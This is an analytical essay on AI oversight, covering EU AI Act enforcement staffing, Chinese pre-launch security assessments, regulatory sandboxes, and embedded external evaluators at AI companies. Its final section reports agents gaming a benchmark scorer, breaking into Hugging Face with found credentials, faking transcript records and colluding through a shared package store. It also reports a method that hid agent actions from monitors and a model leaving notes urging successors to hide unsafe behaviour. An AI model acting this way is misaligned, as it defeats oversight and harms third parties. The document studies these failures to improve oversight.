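The EU unit that checks the most powerful models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Other reports give 35 or 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described 38 people as an addition to the AI Office, which may be another count of the same unit. The whole office has about 145 staff, most of whom do other work. The researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that supervising these models needs more than 150 staff, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, and eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030. Britain's AISI, which has no enforcement duties, already had more than 100 technical staff in April.

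The EU's rigid pay scales are part of the problem because they compete poorly with AI companies' salaries, and hiring takes months. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a career in telecoms policy, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

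A small unit can ask ten companies the same questions in a week but can't test ten models in that time. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about it (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and can interview company staff during investigations. Both take little effort and help it learn what to ask for. The power to demand a model's weights is of little use until the test environments are ready, since the Commission would need somewhere safe to run the weights and people able to study them.

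### Europe and Claude Mythos

Complaints about the EU's lack of access began in April 2026, when Britain's AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview and the EU's authorities had not. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that Politico asked, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. In The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, pointed out that Anthropic had not released Mythos on the EU market, so the Act's binding duties did not apply. The Decoder itself blamed the lack of a European body that could work with the companies at AISI's technical level. Anthropic had signed the Code, so it was not refusing European oversight in general.

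In May, Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. A Commission spokesperson said that once the office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". Anthropic's difficulty gave OpenAI a reason to cooperate, and *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, by LaCasse, reports that OpenAI meanwhile offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model.

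Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The two sides then had to settle, among other things, how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used the model (Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*). The US government also had to agree, and at first opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. The June export order caused further delay. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

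The Commission attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" rather than to its own new powers, and ENISA does not enforce the AI Act. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that nobody had said which configuration ENISA was testing, or what would happen if it found a serious problem. From August, the AI Office could arguably have demanded access under Article 92 to the model underlying Mythos 5, because Anthropic had been selling Fable 5, which shares that model, worldwide since July. Its claim to Mythos 5.1 would have been weaker, for the same reasons that would have limited a British access law.

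### China: pass first, then launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not systems that a company or university uses only internally. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include almost any public chatbot, must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both the internet regulator and an office of the Communist Party, runs the process.

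A company first tests its own service against the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which the standards committee TC260 published in February 2024 and which later became the basis of a national standard. It then sends its provincial CAC office an application form, a report of the self-assessment, the user agreement, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. After the provincial review, the central CAC makes the decision, and officials test the model with their own questions. Under Article 19 of the Measures, inspectors can also require a company to explain the sources, scale and labelling of its training data and how its algorithms work.

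The 2024 document sets numerical thresholds for the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It must test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer. This separate set includes questions on China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics.

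The first category of risk, violations of "core socialist values", covers political content such as subverting state power, damaging the national image and undermining national unity, along with terrorism, violence and obscenity. The other four are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two categories and at least 20 on each risk in the other three. The document also tells companies to watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for these.

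The test would rarely catch such dangers anyway. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, and a dangerous behaviour that appears once in 1,000 runs would add only one on average. The design suits a regulator worried about what a chatbot commonly tells millions of people.

In July 2024 the Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* that officials were questioning models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, often about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company said a CAC team did the audit in its conference room. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked competitors what might have gone wrong, and passed on its second attempt. The process took months, and the Measures set no deadline for the review. Baidu's chatbot, one of the first approved, opened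 to the public 16 days after the Measures took effect, but Baidu had evidently prepared beforehand.

The CAC had listed 302 services with completed filings by the end of 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025, an average of 37 new listings a month during 2025. Another 435 products built on models that had already passed went through a lighter registration. The speed suggests that the review is largely standardised. A company that passes gets a public listing it can show to customers.

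### Trust under a legal duty

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion |
| When officials test | If the Commission decides to, usually after asking for documents | Before launch, for every covered service |
| Main dangers covered | Chemical, biological and nuclear harm, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Banned political and other content, discrimination, commercial and personal harm |
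| What a refusal costs | Fines, restriction or removal from the market | No legal launch |

The strongest advantage of a legal duty is equal treatment. The Commission sent similar questions to American and Chinese developers, while Britain's access varied with each company's goodwill and with American policy. Companies also know in advance what the Commission can demand, how long they have to answer a charge and where to appeal. Anthropic had no such certainty on 12 June. China's published pass marks give its companies some certainty too, though the Hangzhou company still had to guess why it had failed.

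The usual objection is that companies under a legal duty hand over only what the request covers. The Act gives them some reason to do so. It has no general promise that the Commission will not use a company's admissions in a structured dialogue to open a case against it, although companies in the Act's regulatory sandboxes get some protection from fines. A lawyer would therefore probably advise an engineer to answer only the question asked. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, identifies information that can go missing this way. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but no rule compels them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, under which companies could still make them freely but could not hide them.

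There is little evidence so far that legal powers make companies less open, because the EU has had them for only four months. Europe got Mythos much later than Britain, which has no such powers, but most of that delay happened before August and had other causes. An open letter from the Future Society and other groups points to a different weakness, according to Uuk. The most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. If the AI Office could do that, a company would gain less by answering narrowly.

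In China, much of a company's filing concerns what its model says about the state. The company therefore has every reason to train the model on the subjects officials ask about, and little reason to volunteer evidence of the model's skill at cyberattacks. A foreign bank learns almost nothing about security from such a filing, and a Chinese citizen can't treat it as independent protection. For security findings, both have to look to outside tests, such as the British and American test of Kimi K3.

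## Regulatory sandboxes: supervised trials that help products reach the market

The European Commission and China's internet regulator examine AI products to find out whether their developers have met the rules. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator also helps the developer meet them. A company tests a new product for a limited time under the regulator's supervision and gets guidance and some legal relief. Regulators say they want useful products to reach the market faster, so sandboxes are the clearest attempt to check safety and promote sales through the same arrangement.

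Regulatory sandboxes began in finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees banks, insurers and other financial firms, opened the first one in 2016 for companies with new kinds of financial product. More than fifty countries have since introduced sandboxes for finance, according to *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024). The EU's AI Act now requires every member state to offer one for AI.

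### One company's route through an EU sandbox

Suppose a software company with 30 employees has built a program that ranks job applicants. The AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, so the company will have to show, among other things, that it has controlled the risk of discrimination and that people can oversee the program.

The company applies to its national sandbox. Under Article 58 of the EU AI Act, the authority must answer within three months, using transparent and fair selection criteria. Small companies enter free, though the authority may recover exceptional costs. The company can apply together with a customer, such as an employer that has agreed to try the program.

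The two sides then agree a sandbox plan, which sets out the aims, conditions, timetable and methods of the trial. If the trial will involve real applicants, the plan must also cover their involvement and include specific safeguards for them. Article 57 of the EU AI Act also brings in the data protection authority, because CVs are personal data.

The Act leaves the design of the trial to the plan. Here the employer might let the program rank 2,000 applications while its recruiters judge them without seeing the rankings, so that the trial does not affect who is hired. If the comparison shows that the program marks down women who have taken career breaks, the authority explains what the Act requires and supervises the company's attempts to repair the program. If no repair works, the authority can suspend the company's participation temporarily or permanently, and must inform the Commission's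 AI Office if it does.

At the end of the trial, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. On request, it also gives the company written proof of the activities completed successfully. The company can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Assessors must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up the procedure to a reasonable extent, but can still fail the product.

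### Relief from fines, but not from lawsuits

Authorities can't fine a company for breaking the AI Act while it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the trial and gave guidance on complying with it.

Because this safe harbour is part of the Act, a company need not rely on one official's promise. But the authority keeps its other powers, so a company that reveals a serious flaw may still have to change or abandon the product.

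The company also remains liable for any damage the trial does to other people. If the program cost an applicant a job through unlawful discrimination, the applicant could still sue. I think the Act is right to treat fines and compensation differently, since a fine is owed to the state, which can waive it, while compensation is owed to the person harmed.

A company can also test a high-risk system on real people without entering a sandbox. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* used to allow this only for the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment. The Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) extended it to AI in some regulated products, including medical devices. For others, such as cars and aircraft, *Art. 60a AI Act Testing of high-risk AI systems* lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests. The company still needs a test plan, but it gets no exit report and no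 relief from fines.

### Sandboxes that open late

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox, which they may share with other countries. The Omnibus extended the deadline to 2 August 2027.

The new date could leave the recruitment company only one month in a sandbox before the high-risk rules apply to its software from 2 December 2027. If its country opens a sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to answer the company's application, the company will enter on 2 November. On the same timetable, a maker of medical devices would have nine months, because the rules for AI in regulated products start in August 2028.

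The Commission must also adopt common rules on how companies enter, take part in and leave sandboxes. It consulted on a draft until 30 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*, and the draft lets authorities recover costs from larger companies. The Commission had not adopted the rules by April 2026, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) appeared.

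That briefing also raised the risk that companies will choose the most lenient sandbox. The Act increases this risk because the common rules must give participation in one country the same legal effect in all the others. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points to a related difficulty for member states, which have to build enough expertise and coordinate with one another while making their sandboxes attractive enough for companies to apply. An authority with few applicants could be tempted to attract more by asking fewer hard questions.

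Spain set up its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the AI Act was final. In 2025 the government chose 12 high-risk systems for it, in fields that included employment and biometrics. At the end of that year, Spain's AI supervision agency published 16 guides to the Act that drew on this work. Any company can read them, including those that did not get one of the sandbox's 12 places.

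Norway's data protection authority has run a sandbox for AI since 2021 without waiving any rules. One of the four projects in its first round came from the welfare agency, NAV, which wanted to predict which people on sick leave would still be off work some weeks later, so that it could hold fewer unnecessary meetings. The authority concluded that NAV probably had a legal basis for using the predictions, but it was much less sure that NAV could train the system on past claimants' records. NAV therefore learnt, before putting the system to use, that it might need a clearer law to go further, though this did not help the product reach anyone.

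The British government's proposed AI Growth Lab would go further than any of these. In October 2025 the government asked for evidence on the plan, a set of sandboxes across many industries in which officials could temporarily relax particular rules and make the change permanent if the trial went well. Under the proposal, officials could not relax rules on safety, fundamental rights, workers' protection or consumer protection. Those limits would rule out the most dangerous exemptions, but officials would often have to argue about whether a rule on record-keeping, for example, is a safety rule.

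### Medical products in the AI Airlock

The AI Airlock shows in more detail what a regulator can learn. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, including software, ran the pilot from spring 2024 to March 2025. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), 40 companies applied, five entered and four finished. Lenus Health, whose product predicts serious complications of lung disease, withdrew.

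| Product | What the trial examined | What the MHRA learned |
|---|---|---|
| Philips's AutoImpression, which drafts the summary of a radiology report | 4,000 artificial radiology reports written by a language model | No British rule covers whether such data can serve as evidence, and one model checking another may repeat its errors |
| AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which answers medical questions | 436 questions, compared with a baseline model | SmartGuideline invented nothing, while the baseline did so 23 times |
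| OncoFlow, which supports cancer care | Ways to explain the product's output to different people | The rules do not specify what explanation a clinician, patient or regulator needs |
| Newton's Tree's FAMOS, which monitors AI tools in hospitals | 180 reports at two hospital sites | Staff at one site relied too heavily on the AI tool |

SmartGuideline avoids inventing answers by first looking up the relevant passages in the guidelines of NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments. The baseline model made 23 errors, a rate of about 5%, so the improvement is too large to be luck. But a product that makes no errors in 436 questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.7% (three divided by 436), or around 70 invented answers if clinicians asked it 10,000 questions. The MHRA accepted that such errors may be too rare to appear before a product goes on sale, and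 wants users to report them afterwards.

Testing a model alone can't reveal problems like the over-reliance on AI at one hospital, which the MHRA linked to clinicians' tiredness, time pressure, distraction and level of experience. In the MHRA's real-world tests, clinicians used the products alongside their normal work with anonymised patient data, and nobody used the output to decide a patient's treatment. That protected patients, but clinicians may be more or less careful when a decision depends on the answer.

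In the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, 51 companies applied and the MHRA chose seven products. One was TORTUS, which turns speech in a consultation into notes. The MHRA wanted to establish when such a product goes from recording what was said to influencing the diagnosis, because stricter rules may then apply. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concluded that products built on language models can begin to do things outside their intended purpose if nothing actively restrains them. It also found that people tend to check an AI product less as they get used to it being right, so human review may become a weaker safeguard over time.

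The Airlock has not yet changed any binding rule by itself. Its reports are not formal guidance, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page. The second report recommends guidance on how much a company may change an AI device without a new approval, and on when software counts as a medical device. The findings also went to a national commission on AI in healthcare, which heard from patients, clinicians and industry too. By October 2026 the government had accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

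The research agency Woodnewton independently evaluated the second phase. Participants were very satisfied, and their most consistent request was for the MHRA to turn what it had learned into clearer guidance. Their satisfaction is a sign that companies felt able to speak openly, which is important for a regulator that wants to hear about problems, but it does not show whether patients are safer. A third phase, which opened for applications in the autumn, will focus on monitoring products after they go on sale.

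### Banks and insurers in AI Live Testing

The FCA's AI Live Testing lets firms try products that are nearly ready on real customers. Seven firms joined the first group in October 2025, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Eight more began testing in April 2026, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, according to the FCA (2026). Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, appears in both groups, so 14 companies have taken part. Their products include investment support, explanations of credit scores, detection of money laundering, and AI agents that make payments.

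The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* divides a trial into three phases. In the discovery phase, the firm, the FCA and its technical contractor, Advai, discuss the product's purpose and how it could harm customers or markets. In the second phase, they judge whether the firm's planned tests, controls and monitoring deal with those risks. In the third, the firm puts the product into use and monitors it against the agreed measures, and the FCA helps assess the results. Trials for each group of firms last about six months.

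The FCA can give a firm individual guidance, or waive or modify one of its own requirements where appropriate. Unlike the AI Act, it does not rule out fines. It can also end a firm's participation at any time.

Companies had wanted more protection. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), which covers 67 responses, reports that respondents asked for "regulatory comfort" and for the trials to be kept separate from ordinary supervision. Both requests stem from the commitment problem. But if a trial showed that a bank's chatbot was misleading customers, complete separation would keep that finding from the bank's supervisors, who would be best placed to stop it.

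On 19 October 2026 the FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice, drawn from AI Live Testing, supervision and talks with industry, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). One firm kept a live list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable, so its chatbot could flag people who needed a human adviser. Other firms launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them and had no clear way to report risks as they appeared, as the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports. The FCA added no new rules. Because the case studies combine several sources, outsiders can't tell how much the FCA learned from the trials.

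The FCA's own evaluation of AI Live Testing should help with that. It was due at the end of 2026, but the FCA now expects to publish it in the first quarter of 2027.

### What sandboxes do for a company's finances

The best evidence on whether sandboxes help companies comes from the FCA's original sandbox. Comparing its members with ordinary start-ups would be misleading, because the FCA chose firms it found promising, which investors might have liked anyway.

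The FCA admitted firms to its sandbox in groups at different times, so Cornelli and colleagues could compare firms that had already entered with firms the FCA would accept later. If funding rises for the first group but not yet for the later ones, the FCA's choice of firms can't fully explain the difference.

Firms raised 15% more capital after they entered the sandbox, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. For example, a firm with a 20% chance of finding investors in a given period would then have a 30% chance. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. An earlier version of the study, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues' *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), also compared sandbox firms with firms that never entered and got similar results, which makes the finding more convincing.

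The design can't rule out that some of the 15% is due to timing, because a firm decides when to apply and may do so just as it is ready to launch and look for money. The firms were also financial start-ups from the sandbox's early years, and the effect on a large bank or an established AI company would probably be much smaller.

In its 2017 review of the sandbox's first year, the FCA reported that it had accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and that 41 had tested their products. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group continued towards a wider launch, and at least 40% received investment during or after their tests. Around a third of the first group changed their business model significantly because of what they learned. These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show what the firms would have done without the sandbox. The changes in business models are the most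 relevant to safety, because they suggest that the trials altered some products rather than just approving them.

Cornelli and colleagues found evidence that the sandbox helped by giving investors more information about firms they found hard to judge, and by reducing the cost and uncertainty of regulation. Neither effect requires the product to be safe for customers. For example, a lending app might earn more because it steers anxious borrowers towards expensive loans. If the FCA confirmed that the app needed no extra licence, investors would be more willing to fund it, but borrowers would be no better off.

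The study measured funding, survival and patents. Survival is somewhat connected to safety, because customers can lose money when a financial firm collapses, but none of the three outcomes measures complaints, refunds or losses. A researcher could use the same comparison between early and late groups to find out whether sandbox firms treat their customers better. This would directly test the claim that one relationship can serve both aims, but I have not found anyone who has done it.

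### Favoured firms and borrowed names

Sandboxes have few places. The Airlock's first two rounds attracted 91 applications and admitted 12 companies, about 13%. Those 12 got months of the regulator's attention, while rivals had to interpret the same unclear rules alone. Applicants to AI Live Testing must also show that their product could contribute to British economic growth, an unusual requirement from a regulator that is about to examine the product's risks.

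The FCA's selection panel tries to include both small and large firms, and the AI Act makes entry free for small companies. Companies left out benefit more when regulators publish the lessons from the trials. The MHRA has published long reports on named products, and the FCA's case studies are open to every firm. EU authorities must publish annual reports or summaries, but a company's exit report stays private unless the company and the authority both agree to publish it. A rival could therefore wait a year for a general account of advice that the participant received immediately.

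Companies admitted to sandboxes also differ from those that aren't. To join AI Live Testing, a firm must already have identified its product's risks and done some testing. If these firms later have few problems, the reason may be that they were careful before they joined. This is a serious problem for measuring whether sandboxes make products safer, but less so for a regulator that wants to know where its rules are unclear, because careful firms are probably good at finding the gaps.

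The regulator's name can mislead customers more directly. Some respondents to the FCA thought live testing could help the market tell responsible uses of AI from riskier ones. Under the FCA's terms of reference, the scheme does not cover auditing or technical certification, but a bank's customer is more likely to see a headline about the trial than to read those terms. The study of British start-ups is a reason to take this concern seriously, since part of the sandbox's value to a firm seems to come from what investors infer from its entry. A company gets some of that benefit as soon as it is chosen, before any testing takes place.

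Defenders can fairly answer that investors are right to draw some conclusion from a firm's participation, because the regulator has examined it more closely than other firms, but that conclusion should depend on the results. A simple remedy would be to let a company advertise its participation only if it publishes the exit report, including the problems found and what it did about them. Britain's AI Security Institute faces the same difficulty when developers mention its work.

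The hardest criticism to answer is that sandboxes are too small. The FCA and the Bank of England found that 86% of financial firms now use AI, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), and 14 companies have been through live testing. The Airlock has £1.2 million a year until 2029. The European Parliamentary Research Service cites a World Bank warning that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh a sandbox's benefits. Regulators reply that sandboxes are meant to find out what the rules should say, and that a few well-chosen products are enough for that. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes its results as only a snapshot of the companies' continuing tests. The regulators' reply is a good defence of the Airlock as research, but a trial that gives only a snapshot can't replace ordinary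 approval and monitoring.

### Why frontier models rarely enter

The law keeps most frontier models out of sandboxes. National sandboxes under the AI Act are for AI systems, meaning products such as the recruitment program, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus does allow the AI Office to open its own sandbox for systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a model company's own assistant. Smaller companies would have priority over the largest developers.

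Regulators also have a practical reason to test the finished product. Towers (2026), in *AI Live Testing*, explains that the FCA distinguishes the AI model from the system around it because it thinks the risks and benefits depend on the use. A model that writes good summaries may be harmless in a bank's archive and dangerous in a chatbot that advises people in debt. Testing the finished product suits the harms that the FCA is responsible for, but it would miss the dangers that Britain's AI Security Institute looks for, such as skill in cyberattacks, because no bank would offer its customers an unprotected model.

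A frontier developer also has less to gain. It already has lawyers, investors and direct contact with officials, and it can show that it complies by signing the EU's Code of Practice. It has more to lose from delay. A developer earning $20 million a day would lose about $1.8 billion in sales if it waited three months for a decision on its application before releasing a model.

Frontier models do get into sandboxes indirectly, inside other companies' products. The regulator then faces much the same problem as the company that bought the model. Respondents to the FCA said that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose how a model works, its known biases or its margins of error, and that some suppliers update large models in ways users cannot see. A bank could finish six months of live testing and find that the model inside its product is no longer the one it tested. The FCA plans to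 work with frontier AI companies on rules for AI agents that handle money, which may give it a chance to question the suppliers directly.

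## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Regulators who run sandboxes examine products that are nearly ready for customers, and government testers usually see a frontier model only in the weeks around its release. Neither group would have noticed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents were taking an internal test and most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

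An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company for a time, with some of the access its staff have. So far these assessors have come mainly from private organisations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for letting them in. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and a badly behaved model could do harm in that time. Many risks also depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by prompting a model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded assessor, but the Hugging Face case supports the argument.

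### Six days with the transcripts

On 29 July, METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate the break-in, which the company had disclosed eight days earlier. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string (a flag) as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents stuck on such tasks found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although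 OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

Within hours the agents worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task. They expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. One agent found working login credentials on the internet, and later found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return unrelated data. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent faked part of the record by appearing to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the scorer, not about fooling people.

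The investigators drew their evidence from the message store, the transcripts, which included raw reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so testers with access only to a model would have learnt nothing.

The investigators got much better evidence by returning twice. On the first visit, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, which left out agents that had used the message store without attacking anyone. On the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the store. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one, a check they could not have made if the investigation had ended after two days. They concluded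 that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the agents' messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

Most transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators could not read them all and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. These agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and they made errors that the investigators missed for some time. In one case, a summary failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been running Sol. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that Sol had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

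OpenAI also limited what the investigators could ask. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and what repairs it planned. OpenAI also set the period covered, which ended on 13 July, although agents went on to compromise the company's own infrastructure after that. The company could redact any non-public information, and it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning in the published version, compared with more than 100 in the private report. The investigators stated at the top of the published version that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

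Despite these limits, the investigation established much that outsiders would otherwise have had to take on trust. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the investigation also informed the company's own analysis.

### Earlier visits and a review of the monitors

METR says it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, using unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of 2026 extended the method to four companies' internal models. An assessor who works with several companies can compare them, which the companies' own staff can't do without seeing a rival's secrets.

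According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", and so could have done so. A rogue deployment is an agent running without permission in pursuit of its own goals, such as getting more computing power. Finding a weakness at all four companies is more useful to regulators than finding it at one, since it suggests that the whole industry needs a remedy.

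METR and Redwood again each sent one researcher to OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, to attack the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a method that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get round security limits and act with a user's full permissions.

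OpenAI received a 61-page report and fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards. The public received a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it removed. They also did not check the fixes, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for them, as it did after Britain's AISI broke the safeguards of GPT-5.5. The company therefore got most of the safety benefit, while outsiders got little evidence for judging it.

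### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and committed his company to the first step alone. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) quotes him promising outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to Anthropic's systems. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised to adopt Amodei's idea of "independent evaluators with employee-like access", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

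Both companies had filed confidentially to go public. A favourable report from a respected outsider could reassure investors worried by the summer's incidents, but an unfavourable one could do far more damage than a bad product review. The offer of access was a credible signal only if the evaluators were free to publish bad news.

In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies committed to a looser version of the idea, agreeing to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess their safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

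On 3 December the companies set deadlines of 31 December for hiring an auditor and 31 January for minimum internal standards. These are loose too. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract. By the end of December each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

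### Anthropic lets METR in

Agreeing on the details of the promise took time. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, and on 15 October it announced that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

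Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what was redacted. METR had worse terms when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is at the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. At the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. At the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Starting a new organisation there is a sensible way to build trust, but Anthropic decides who moves up.

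Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators see evidence the company can't make public and then publish their conclusions. The public still has to trust an evaluator, such as METR, but doesn't have to trust Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a pilot phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and retest the monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how well its finished models follow their developers' intentions. Goodfire will study the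 models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research published the fullest terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), under which a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will study subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already published one example, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

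Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
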